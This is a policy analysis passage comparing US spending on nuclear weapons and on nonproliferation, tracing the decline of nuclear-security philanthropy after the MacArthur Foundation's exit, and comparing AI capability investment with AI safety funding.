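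Such projections are partly mechanical. Each of the program's three lines grows by 2% a year after FY2027, and future administrations will submit their own requests. The planners adjusted other lines but made no similar correction for Global Material Security. They projected that reactor conversion funding would rise by 11% in FY2028, as one would expect when carried-over money runs out, and that material removal funding would fall by 28% after its busy year.

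The department also attributes the smaller budget to greater efficiency, larger contributions from partner countries and a concentration on the work that benefits the United States most. Unlike carried-over money, these reasons would justify a permanent reduction. Carried-over money may soften the cut in FY2027, but the projections suggest that the administration intends to keep the program smaller.

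### The dispute in Congress

At an April 29 hearing of the Senate subcommittee that writes the NNSA's appropriation, some members asked about cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee raised workforce problems again on May 13. The Congressional Research Service describes these exchanges but doesn't report how many jobs were lost. The FY2027 request would fund 1,992 federal employees across the NNSA and raise the salaries account by 10%, to $577 million. House appropriators would hold it at $525 million. These figures don't show how many nonproliferation specialists have left, and they exclude the contractors' employees at the national laboratories, who do much of the technical work.

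The House Appropriations Committee approved its energy and water bill on May 20 by 34 to 25. The bill would give DNN $305 million less than the administration requested and Weapons Activities 8% more than the regular FY2026 appropriation. In its report, the committee said the nonproliferation cuts were meant "to reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States" and to focus Global Material Security on the work that matters most to national security. The committee's Democrats replied that the bill would leave Americans more vulnerable to nuclear threats.

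The dependency argument is somewhat persuasive where a partner government can afford to maintain equipment that Americans installed. It is weaker where the partner cannot or will not pay, because stolen material could threaten the United States no matter who was responsible for guarding it.

Two Democrats, Lloyd Doggett of Texas and Bill Foster of Illinois, proposed moving $100 million into the Global Material Security account and $3 million into detecting foreign weapons programs. The $100 million equals about three-quarters of the cut in the administration's request. The amendment list in the House Rules Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) does not mark either proposal as approved for a floor vote. On June 23, the Rules Committee adopted terms for debating the bill, but the House set them aside on July 13.

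The final FY2027 figure may differ from the House's, as it did the previous year. For FY2026 the House proposed $1.98 billion for DNN, 17% below the FY2025 level, but the final law provided $2.37 billion. A similar compromise for FY2027 could bring the account close to the administration's request, but it would not necessarily reverse the cut to Global Material Security, because the administration requested that cut too.

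Progress on the full-year spending bills has been slow since July. Picon (2026) reported late that month, in *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*, that appropriators were still stuck on them. Congress then passed the stopgap that runs to December 11. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee released several bills, including one for energy and water, which gave the two chambers texts to negotiate over.

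On December 8 the House Appropriations Committee proposed another stopgap, with full-year funding only for Congress's own operations, military construction and veterans' programs (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). Temporary funding for the remaining agencies, including the NNSA, would continue until March 19, 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). If the measure becomes law, almost half of FY2027 could be over before Congress decides on either the cut to Global Material Security or the increase for counterterrorism.

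## Spending on weapons and spending on reducing their risk

The FY2027 request would cut the NNSA's nonproliferation programs and increase warhead funding by $7.06 billion over the regular FY2026 appropriation. That increase is almost three times the size of the entire DNN account.

### Warheads and nonproliferation in one budget

For FY2026, Congress gave Weapons Activities $20.378 billion and Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) $2.367 billion, a ratio of 8.6 to 1. The FY2027 request of $27.441 billion for Weapons Activities and $2.390 billion for DNN would raise the ratio to 11.5 to 1.

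The 2025 reconciliation law accounts for more than half of that rise. Counting all of its $3.885 billion for warheads toward FY2026 makes that year's ratio 10.3 to 1. This is slightly too high, because $400 million for a cruise missile warhead carries over into FY2027, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*. Moving that sum to FY2027 makes the ratios 10.1 to 1 for FY2026 and 11.7 to 1 for FY2027.

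The amounts below come from NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Billions of dollars | Weapons Activities | DNN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 enacted | 19.293 | 2.396 | 8.1 to 1 |
| FY2026 enacted, regular appropriation | 20.378 | 2.367 | 8.6 to 1 |
| FY2026 with all reconciliation money | 24.263 | 2.367 | 10.3 to 1 |
| FY2027 requested | 27.441 | 2.390 | 11.5 to 1 |
| FY2031 projected | 29.694 | 2.587 | 11.5 to 1 |

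The ratio stays level after FY2027 only because the planners raised both accounts by about 2% a year. Congress may choose differently, but the House appropriators' bill would not change the balance much. It would give the NNSA 17% less than the administration wants, but it cuts nonproliferation too, so the ratio would still be about 10.6 to 1.

Almost half of the requested increase for weapons would go to Production Modernization, which rebuilds the plants that make warhead materials and components. Its budget would rise 65% to $8.79 billion. The most expensive part is producing pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* puts plutonium modernization at $4.9 billion, up from $3.4 billion in FY2026 and about twice the DNN account.

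Current policy calls for 80 pits a year. But *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the NNSA's draft environmental study examines making up to 205, and the House Armed Services Committee's bill would set a goal of at least 180 by 2050. The request also includes about $100 million to study new weapon designs, one of them probably a bomb for destroying deep bunkers.

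Some of the money in Weapons Activities pays for nuclear security in the IAEA's sense. The FY2027 request includes $1.31 billion for protecting the weapons sites and $587 million for moving warheads and material under guard. Counting both sums as spending on risk reduction instead lowers the ratio to 6.0 to 1. Counting only the nonproliferation programs within DNN, without counterterrorism, incident response and pensions, raises it to 16.2 to 1. Guarding American warheads reduces the risk of theft, but the United States needs those guards because it has the warheads, so it makes more sense to treat them as a cost of the arsenal.

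### Missiles, submarines and other countries' arsenals

Weapons Activities covers warheads, while the Pentagon pays for the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the two departments' combined costs every two years. Its latest projection, CBO (2025), is $946 billion for 2025 through 2034, or about $95 billion a year, not adjusted for inflation.

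Of that total, $357 billion would go to operating and sustaining the forces, $309 billion to modernizing delivery systems and their warheads, $72 billion to weapons laboratories and plants, and $79 billion to command, communications and early-warning systems. The remaining $129 billion is an allowance for overruns, based on cost growth in similar programs. The projection leaves out the cleanup of old production sites, for which the Energy Department wants $8.2 billion in FY2027 alone.

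CBO's total is probably too low. It was based on plans that the Biden administration submitted in March 2024, before the reconciliation law, and did not include a large cost increase already identified in the Sentinel missile program. CBO expected annual budgets, without the allowance for overruns, to peak at $91 billion in 2031. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the FY2027 request at $98 billion, already above that peak, though the Pentagon may assign costs to the nuclear mission differently. The $98 billion is about 38 times the $2.61 billion requested for DNN and Cooperative Threat Reduction together.

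Nuclear forces accounted for 3.9% of US defense funding in 2014 and 7.4% of planned funding for 2025. The United States went several decades without fielding new nuclear weapons or delivery systems, and almost everything it kept in service now needs refurbishment or replacement within about twenty years. The timing of the increase therefore depends largely on the age of the hardware, and press attention explains little of the growth.

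The best-known global estimate of nuclear weapons spending comes from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), an advocacy group. ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026) puts the nine nuclear-armed states' spending at $118.8 billion in 2025, of which the United States spent $69.2 billion. The estimate covers developing and operating warheads and their delivery systems. It excludes environmental cleanup and compensation for victims of nuclear use and testing.

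The national figures vary widely in quality. For Britain, ICAN starts from published accounts and subtracts the cost of submarines that carry only conventional weapons. China publishes no reliable figures, so ICAN assumes that nuclear weapons take 4% of its military spending, based on studies from 2011 and 2020. If the true share were 8%, the world total would rise by $13.5 billion. For North Korea, ICAN multiplies an assumed military share of national income by an assumed nuclear share of military spending.

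The United States, Britain and France, which publish much more about their budgets, account for three-quarters of the total. The American figure is also flawed because it adds money Congress provided for warheads to money the Pentagon only requested for delivery systems. Even so, it is within about 5% of CBO's $65.9 billion for the same year, so the group's opposition to nuclear weapons does not seem to have inflated its numbers much.

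### Whether weapons spending reduces risk

These ratios treat spending on weapons as separate from spending on risk reduction, a division that supporters of deterrence reject. They argue that an adversary who expects devastating retaliation will not attack, that allies who trust American protection have less reason to build their own bombs, and that both effects depend on working weapons. The NNSA describes its stockpile programs in these terms and lists nonproliferation, safeguards and counterterrorism among the parts of the nation's "deterrence capability." By this reasoning, both sums in the FY2027 request go toward reducing nuclear risk, for a total of about $29.8 billion.

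ICAN holds that spending on nuclear weapons makes everyone less safe. Nuclear-armed governments say they will disarm when security conditions improve, but ICAN argues that building new weapons keeps those conditions from improving. New systems also commit governments for a long time. ICAN expects the Sentinel missile to remain in service past 2100.

Much of the disagreement over new weapons spending is about how rivals respond. Some of the spending defeats its purpose if American production leads Russia and China to build more. But if they would expand anyway, American restraint gains little and might embolden them. History gives critics of the spending only limited support, since North Korea built its arsenal during the decades when the United States was fielding no new nuclear weapons.

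Deterrence is a stronger argument for keeping existing warheads safe and reliable than for adding new capabilities. A bomb that can destroy deep bunkers may discourage an attack, but it may also lead an enemy to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its leaders or missiles. A supporter of deterrence could therefore accept most of the Weapons Activities budget and still doubt the new designs.

Estimates of how neglected nuclear risk is depend heavily on whether Weapons Activities count as risk reduction. Counting them makes the NNSA's contribution more than twelve times as large as counting DNN alone. A critic would treat part of the weapons budget as a source of risk that DNN has to offset.

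### Building AI and making it safe

A similar comparison for AI would divide spending on more capable systems by spending on making them safe. Neither amount appears in a public budget. The nearest large figure is capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, much of it for data centers and their chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' October guidance and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, about six times ICAN's estimate of spending on all the world's nuclear arsenals. The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter.

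Dividing the middle of that range by the roughly half a billion dollars in AI safety grants in 2025 gives a ratio of nearly 1,500 to 1. This exaggerates the imbalance, partly because the two figures are a year apart and partly because much of the equipment runs ordinary cloud services or is used to answer users' questions. The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power, including what they needed to serve customers. Counting only half of the capital spending would cut the ratio to about 730 to 1. The grant total also excludes the safety work that companies pay for themselves.

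EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's published estimate that internal safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. If all the rest went to making models more capable, that work took about 16 times as much computing power as safety.

This is one company's account of a single week, and it doesn't cover salaries. IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) notes Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so safety's share of the research staff could be well above 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Until they do, readers have to trust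 the company's classification in a way they do not with a congressional appropriation.

Because the safety share is so small, reclassifying a little work can change the ratio of other research to safety a lot. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research and calls 6 of them safety, a ratio of about 16 to 1. If half of the safety work mainly improves the product and an auditor reclassifies it, the split becomes 97 to 3 and the ratio doubles to about 32 to 1. If the auditor instead finds another 6 units of safety work labeled as general research, the split becomes 88 to 12 and the ratio falls to about 7 to 1.

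Including the computing power that serves customers changes the result again. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that devotes 66% of all its computing power to capability research. With Anthropic's split between capability and safety research, this company would use about 4% of its total for safety and about 23 times as much for everything else.

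Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose these shares so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in AI development. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, but it would be much less useful for measuring a safety share of only a few percent.

The right definition also depends on its purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a rule that governments or voluntary agreements could use to limit capability research. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as safety work, so they exempt only narrowly defined safety work. For a donor looking for gaps in safety research, so strict a rule could exclude useful safety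 work that companies already fund, making the field look more neglected than it is.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Congress funds both NNSA accounts in the same bill, and members can propose moving money from one to the other. The 8.6 to 1 ratio in the FY2026 law therefore reflects a choice by Congress. Nobody decides the split for AI as a whole. Technology companies build data centers with their revenue and investors' money, while foundations and governments decide separately what to spend on outside safety research. If a fall in demand halved the companies' capital spending, the ratio of 1,500 to 1 would drop to about 750 to 1 without anyone doing more safety work.

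Managers within a company do face a direct choice, and the source of extra safety resources matters as well as the amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research delays them, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

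Taking resources from capability research to fund safety slows the arrival of more powerful systems, while taking them from customers does not, yet the ratio of capability research to safety is similar in both cases. Starting from 94 units of capability research and 6 of safety, doubling safety gives a ratio of 7.8 to 1 if the extra units come from customers and 7.3 to 1 if they come from capability research.

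In the model's baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, so they illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts.

Commercial competition puts pressure on such choices. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race among companies and countries may be incompatible with safety. Nuclear-armed states also compete, but they don't sell nuclear weapons commercially. Some safety work makes an AI model easier to sell, so AI safety has a source of money that nuclear security lacks. But that money is more likely to fund work on failures that customers notice than work on rare disasters that would mostly harm other people.

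The same overlap means that safety work can speed up AI development. In Gan's model, a company loses little by committing computing power to safety before it knows how well the research will work, except when that research also advances capability. Nuclear security rarely has this problem, because a better fence around a uranium store does not improve a warhead. Dismantling old warheads is a partial exception, because the $91 million requested for it in FY2027 would pay partly for recovering components and materials that the NNSA can use in other weapons.

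## The MacArthur Foundation's exit and the decline of nuclear philanthropy

Many of the outside experts who try to influence how much Congress spends on warheads and on nonproliferation depend on foundations for funding. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) puts private grants for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, equal to 2% of the federal Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which has since left the field, as other foundations had been doing for decades.

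### The decline since 1984

Mitchel Wallerstein, a MacArthur vice president, counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites his figures in discussing the field's money troubles. Two-fifths of the decline had happened by 1988, the year before the Berlin Wall fell, so the end of the Cold War can't fully explain it. The count also starts near a peak of alarm about nuclear weapons. The Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker devoted to nuclear risk, was founded in 1981, and Carnegie and MacArthur started their nuclear programs in 1983 and 1984.

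People in the field gave several reasons at the time. Some funders thought arms control had stalled. Others doubted that their grants had achieved much, and Wallerstein reported in 2001 that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact" on the end of the Cold War. Foundations had also widened their idea of security. *Foundations in Security*, Pasic's review for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the 1990s, described programs that treated environmental damage, human rights and economic development as security problems. It cited a survey by the analyst Mary Lord, who found that grants for peace, security and international affairs had fallen while total foundation giving had grown.

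Pasic warned that it was hard to tell how far grants for the newer issues made up for the loss. Donors moved toward new subjects, as the novelty claim predicts. But the danger of war between the superpowers had also receded, so a donor who followed risk estimates might have made the same change.

The number of foundations in the field does not reliably indicate how much money it receives. Benedict (2004), who ran MacArthur's security program, estimated that peace and security groups received about $40 million a year around 2000 (roughly $73 million in 2024 dollars). The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had supplied $10 million to $12 million of that, left the field in 2000. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a new nonprofit, then committed about $50 million a year from 2001, which fell to about $25 million by 2003.

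NTI nominally more than replaced the funding the field had lost, but it spent much of its money on moving and securing nuclear material, such as highly enriched uranium from laboratories in the former Yugoslavia, and policy groups received fewer grants than they had hoped for. Falling stock prices kept other foundations from making up the difference. Benedict also described donors pressing harder for demonstrable results and replacing general support with one- to three-year project grants. She warned that this could leave organizations "hollowed out."

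### MacArthur's Big Bet

By 2015 the MacArthur Foundation had spent $460 million on security over three decades, according to *Nuclear Challenges*, its own account of the program. That year it reorganized much of its grantmaking into "Big Bets," time-limited programs meant to bring about transformative change. The nuclear program focused on highly enriched uranium and plutonium because every nuclear weapon requires one or the other. MacArthur wanted governments to stop producing weapons-usable material and eliminate their stockpiles, under an agreement negotiated by 2030. Its intermediate goal was a stable "nuclear regime" by 2025, meaning the treaties, institutions and habits of restraint that discourage countries from building or keeping nuclear weapons.

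Between October 2014 and June 2020, the foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations. The grants paid for policy research, training, and unofficial talks that kept experts and officials from rival countries in contact. After Donald Trump's election, the board feared for existing treaties, and in September 2017 it endorsed spending more to protect them. The foundation otherwise kept its methods and expected outcomes, though its grantees now had more chances to limit damage than to achieve transformative change.

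MacArthur had hired the consulting firm ORS Impact to evaluate the strategy. The firm gathered evidence for its main report, *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew et al., 2020), between May 2019 and June 2020. It interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, analyzed how members of Congress talked and voted on nuclear issues, and tracked the production and stocks of nuclear material. It assessed whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the goals, whether the reasoning behind the strategy was sound, and whether world events still offered openings.

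The evaluators had no comparison group and acknowledged that they could not easily separate the effect of MacArthur's money from other influences, so they looked for explanations that several kinds of evidence supported. They also classified gains as "palliative" if they slowed a decline, "stabilizing" if they halted it, and "transformative" if they reversed it.

They found that grantees had helped bring about the closure of the South Carolina plutonium fuel plant and a decision to fund research on running American naval reactors on uranium unsuitable for weapons. Grantees had also worked on options for Japan's surplus plutonium and long-term storage in Finland. Their ideas reached senior congressional staff, and their meetings kept communication open as official relations worsened.

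Most of the gains in protecting the regime eased its problems without solving them. Trump's senior officials distrusted multilateral agreements and were hard to reach, and few members of Congress were engaged. The United States had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and talks on a global ban on producing weapons material had stalled. Gienapp and colleagues judged the regime considerably weaker than when the strategy began. They saw no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 unless conditions improved and the foundation changed both its theory and its grants, and they saw no clear path to an agreement by 2030.

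### The decision and the final program

MacArthur reviewed the strategy in late 2020 and decided to end the program earlier than planned. In early 2021 it announced a final three-year program, the Capstone. The decision drew wide attention that July, after *Politico* reported it. Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge, told Inside Philanthropy that evidence from grantees and experts had shown no clear path to the goal (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*).

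Some people in the field suspect that internal changes mattered more than the evaluation. MacArthur had a new president, and the nuclear program had lost its director, Emma Belcher, with Chang filling in. Belcher was already running the Ploughshares Fund by October 2020, when *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (Longley, 2020) profiled the main donors. The two explanations could both be right, since a discouraging evaluation is easier to act on when a program has no permanent head to defend it.

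The Capstone cost about $30 million, nearly $26 million of which went to four purposes. Ten core organizations received $12.8 million in flexible support. Another $5.5 million went to bringing new people into the field, $4.3 million to research that challenged deterrence theory, and $3.1 million to work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power to limit climate change.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews held between December 2022 and July 2024, about half of them with grantees. Nearly half of the ten core organizations had found some replacement money, counting any form or amount, however small. The evaluators rated progress on this part of the program as good, the best grade of the four, although most of the organizations doubted that they could continue working as before.

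The exit also undercut the foundation's attempt to renew the field. A few grantees said that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

### How much money the field lost

Published estimates of the loss look inconsistent. In Toma's figures, MacArthur accounts for 32% of the total, while the foundation put its share at about 45%. Another common account is that total funding fell from about $50 million a year to $30 million, which implies a 40% share.

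Much of the difference comes from how people average MacArthur's grants. The foundation described the Big Bet as spending about $20 million a year, or $100 million over five years. Toma averaged 2014 through 2020, and $100 million over those seven years is about $14 million a year, close to her figure. The two accounts give nearly the same remainder after subtracting MacArthur's grants: $32 million ($47 million minus $15 million) and $30 million ($50 million minus $20 million).

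The 45% share implies a smaller total. If MacArthur gave $15 million to $20 million a year, all funders together gave $33 million to $44 million, of which $18 million to $24 million came from others. MacArthur's exit probably removed $15 million to $20 million a year, between a third and a half of the money, and left roughly $20 million to $30 million.

These estimates are mostly based on data from the Peace and Security Funding Map, an online database published by the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors that Toma directed, and Candid, a nonprofit that tracks grants. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, written in 2022, lists the Map's yearly totals. The last column adjusts them for inflation using US consumer prices.

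| Year | Nuclear grants on the Map (millions) | 2024 dollars (millions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 | 60 |
| 2017 | 72.9 | 93 |
| 2018 | 83.7 | 105 |
| 2019 | 49.8 | 61 |
| 2020 | 33.5 | 41 |
| 2021 | 27.2 | 31 |

The Map's 2018 peak is probably exaggerated. The Map shows funding nearly doubling between 2016 and 2018, then falling by two-thirds before MacArthur had left. Longley reports that the Funding Index, which the same two organizations compile, recorded only $37 million in nuclear grants for 2018, less than half the Map's total. The Map may have inflated that year by including grants that funders reported late, counting a grant with several purposes in full under each, or assigning all of a multiyear grant to its first year.

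Some of the rise may be real, since MacArthur increased its nuclear giving under the Big Bet. But the Map's total grew by $38 million between 2016 and 2018, which is more than MacArthur gave in a typical year. A rush of donors alarmed by Trump's election and the threats exchanged with North Korea could also explain the rise, and would support the novelty claim, but Longley's account suggests otherwise. In 2018 David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, argued that donors responding to Trump's election had largely overlooked peace groups, which is hard to reconcile with a boom in nuclear giving.

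The low total for 2021, the latest year in the series, may also understate giving, because funders report their own grants, often late, and the data omit anonymous donors. Some decline that year is still likely, because MacArthur's giving had dropped to about $10 million a year under the Capstone.

Estimates of nuclear philanthropy also depend on whether they include NTI. An earlier estimate on Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* page put grants from major US foundations at about $30 million a year. It listed NTI's budget of $17 million to $18 million separately because foundations did not supply most of it. Adding the two would give a total of almost $48 million. Comparing an earlier total that includes NTI with a later one that excludes it would show a large drop even if funding had not changed.

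### Who stepped in

Toma expected the gap after 2023 to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year to nuclear security. Longview was counting on money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Longview had about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023.

The next sizable effort came in April 2025, when Carnegie Corporation of New York formed a consortium with Longview, the donor network Founders Pledge, the peace organization PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) describes launch support of up to $10.2 million, of which Carnegie promised up to $4 million over two years. Carnegie receives applications and circulates them to the members, who each decide what to support and can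 match one another's grants. Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, argue that matching attracts donors by making funding more efficient. They add that coordinated reviews may raise donors' confidence, because members can compare how applicants expect to reduce risk and share what they learn.

Spread over two years, the full sum is $5.1 million a year, about a third of MacArthur's average by Toma's count. Carnegie was already a leading nuclear funder, with about $8 million in grants planned for 2020, so part of its contribution may not be new money. The other members' share is $3.1 million a year, about a fifth of MacArthur's average.

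The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. In January 2026 the members awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page says the promising proposals alone sought more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8% of that amount. Longview is raising money, so it has an interest in showing unmet demand. But even if only a quarter of those proposals deserved support, the consortium could have spent three times as much.

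Three of the 12 projects concern nuclear risks in space and received $1.36 million, a quarter of the money. The consortium's founders had singled out space and artificial intelligence as themes and said they hoped to attract donors worried about new technology. That suggests they thought it would be harder to raise money for work on the older nuclear dangers.

On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced $8.2 million in nuclear grants of its own. Eight of its 20 grants went to consortium projects, so adding the two announcements, which gives $13.6 million, counts those eight grants twice. Each Carnegie grant was at least $300,000, and the eight projects received $4.27 million in all, so the true total is between about $9.4 million and $11.2 million.

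The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined the consortium in January, and the members opened a second call in April. The foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* offers grants of $50,000 to $1 million for work on escalation, verification, and institutions and expertise, with decisions likely in late autumn or winter 2026. Some kinds of work still receive very little money. For example, Founders Pledge estimates that private donors give a total of $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States.

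MacArthur's departure left the field more neglected, but this seems to have attracted only a few donors who already looked for neglected problems. Longview's original plan would have replaced most of the money, but it failed because of a bankruptcy unrelated to nuclear risk. No other large donor took up the work when Longview lost its backing, although Russia had invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

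### Whether leaving was a mistake

MacArthur's defenders can point out that, as the evaluators forecast, 2025 passed without a stable nuclear regime. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. Governments control nuclear policy, and private groups can do little when leaders won't listen. A foundation with a fixed budget has good reason to move money away from a program that is failing by its own measure.

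The 2024 evaluators also found faults in the field itself: the same people had led it for decades, newcomers struggled to establish themselves, and its organizations had not built public support for their policies. Toma wanted new donors to step in but also wrote that some funders keep favorite grantees on "philanthropic life-support" and that some groups should merge or close. An opinion article in The Hill suggested that MacArthur, like the Ford, Hewlett and Rockefeller foundations before it, had lost faith in step-by-step arms control.

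Critics answer that the evaluation did not address whether MacArthur should leave the field. It tested one strategy against two deadlines, and the strategy's goal, a worldwide agreement that every nuclear-armed government would have to accept, was very ambitious for $100 million. In its summary, the MacArthur Foundation warned that applying the findings to the wider field would be "a misuse of this report." The evaluators had listed opportunities for further work, including support for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and rules for new types of reactors. MacArthur could have accepted the findings and chosen a more modest goal.

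The test of whether conditions improved also favors work done in good times. Suppose a treaty has a 60% chance of collapsing without a set of grants and a 50% chance with them. The grants cut the risk of collapse by a sixth, but an evaluator will still see the treaty collapse half the time. Palliative work therefore looks weakest under this test when the danger is growing, which is also when it may be most valuable.

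Big successes in this field are rare and hard to attribute, so five years of results are weak evidence of whether a foundation's grants work. Benedict credited about $2 million in grants with helping to create Cooperative Threat Reduction, a program that had received nearly $8 billion by 2004. Comparing those two figures overstates the return, because Congress would probably have passed a similar law somewhat later without the grants. But if a foundation's value comes from a few such successes, it has to keep experts employed in the years between them.

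The timing strengthens the critics' case. MacArthur's planners had assumed that reaching a stable regime by 2025 would take the full term of a sympathetic president elected in 2020. Joe Biden won that election and extended New START within weeks of taking office, just as the foundation was turning to its final program. Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, responded to the news in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, writing that the exit "comes at a bad time" and citing worsening relations with Moscow and Beijing. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. MacArthur could not have foreseen the invasion, but it knew that its own evaluators considered the regime weaker than in 2015.

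The evidence for abandoning the Big Bet's goal is much stronger than the evidence for leaving the field. To justify a full exit, MacArthur needed to show that the money would do more good elsewhere, and a missed target does not show that. An argument that other fields were more neglected would be weak, because MacArthur kept its climate program, and climate has many more donors. MacArthur could also have stayed at lower cost by continuing its flexible grants to the ten core organizations. These cost about $4.3 million a year, less than a quarter of what the Big Bet had spent, and the evaluators rated them more highly than any other part of the final program.

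## The growth of AI safety philanthropy

Around 2019, donors gave AI safety about $40 million a year, slightly less than the $47 million a year that foundations gave to nuclear issues. By 2025, AI safety funding had grown more than tenfold, to roughly $500 million a year, and funders plan to give well over $1 billion in 2026. The growth is real, but some of the increases look larger than they were because people changed what they counted.

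### Yearly totals since 2014

The earliest series of annual spending figures comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It covers organizations working explicitly to reduce the risk that superintelligent machines would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did almost all of this work, and together they spent $1.75 million. Spending reached $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, though later authors have cited it as about $9 million. These figures count money when researchers spent it, not when donors announced it. They also include an assumed $300,000 for each safety researcher at companies such as Google DeepMind.

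The usual figure for AI safety philanthropy in 2019, $40 million, comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The figure covers only donors who identify with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work where they do the most good. 80,000 Hours averaged Coefficient Giving's grants over 2017 to 2019, because that funder makes large multi-year grants, and added a guess for smaller donors.

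AI received about a tenth of the movement's money, almost exactly as much as biosecurity. In a 2020 survey, people who helped lead the movement thought AI should get 28% of its combined money and labor, about twice the 13% it was estimated to receive. Many respondents worked at organizations focused on the long-term future, so they were likely to favor AI. Still, two years before ChatGPT brought the subject to wide public notice, respondents already wanted AI funding to grow.

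McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (updated 2025) puts total AI safety funding in 2024 at $111 million, including $10 million from the US government's National Science Foundation. That total is much too low. McAleese credited Coefficient Giving with $63.6 million, but the organization says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024. Correcting that entry raises the total to about $216 million. McAleese also counted $19.9 million in grants of all kinds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, while SFF's own chart shows $41 million. McAleese worked from public grant lists in January 2025, and funders often add grants to such lists months late.

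| Year | Total (millions of dollars) | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | AI Impacts | Organizations' spending, with company researchers |
| 2015 | 3.28 | AI Impacts | Same |
| 2016 | 6.56 | AI Impacts | Same |
| 2017 | 10.5 (forecast) | AI Impacts | Same |
| 2019 | 40 | 80,000 Hours | Effective altruist donors, partly a three-year average |
| 2024 | 111 | McAleese | Grants listed by main funders, with some government money |
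| 2025 | 566 | Manifund | Grants by main funders |
| 2026 | 1,852 (expected) | Manifund | Grants made, planned or estimated |

Coefficient, SFF and Longview Philanthropy together gave about 90% more in 2025 than in 2024. Coefficient's giving rose from $168 million to $351 million and Longview's from at most about $30 million to $60 million, while SFF's fell from $41 million to $35 million. Because this compares the same funders in both years, it gives a more believable growth rate than the fivefold increase in the table.

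### How firm the latest totals are

Manifund's 2025 total includes $409 million from Coefficient, the sum of the grants listed by two Coefficient funds. One of these funds, with $85 million in grants, covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up institutions for the field). Using that figure instead of $409 million lowers the 2025 total to $508 million.

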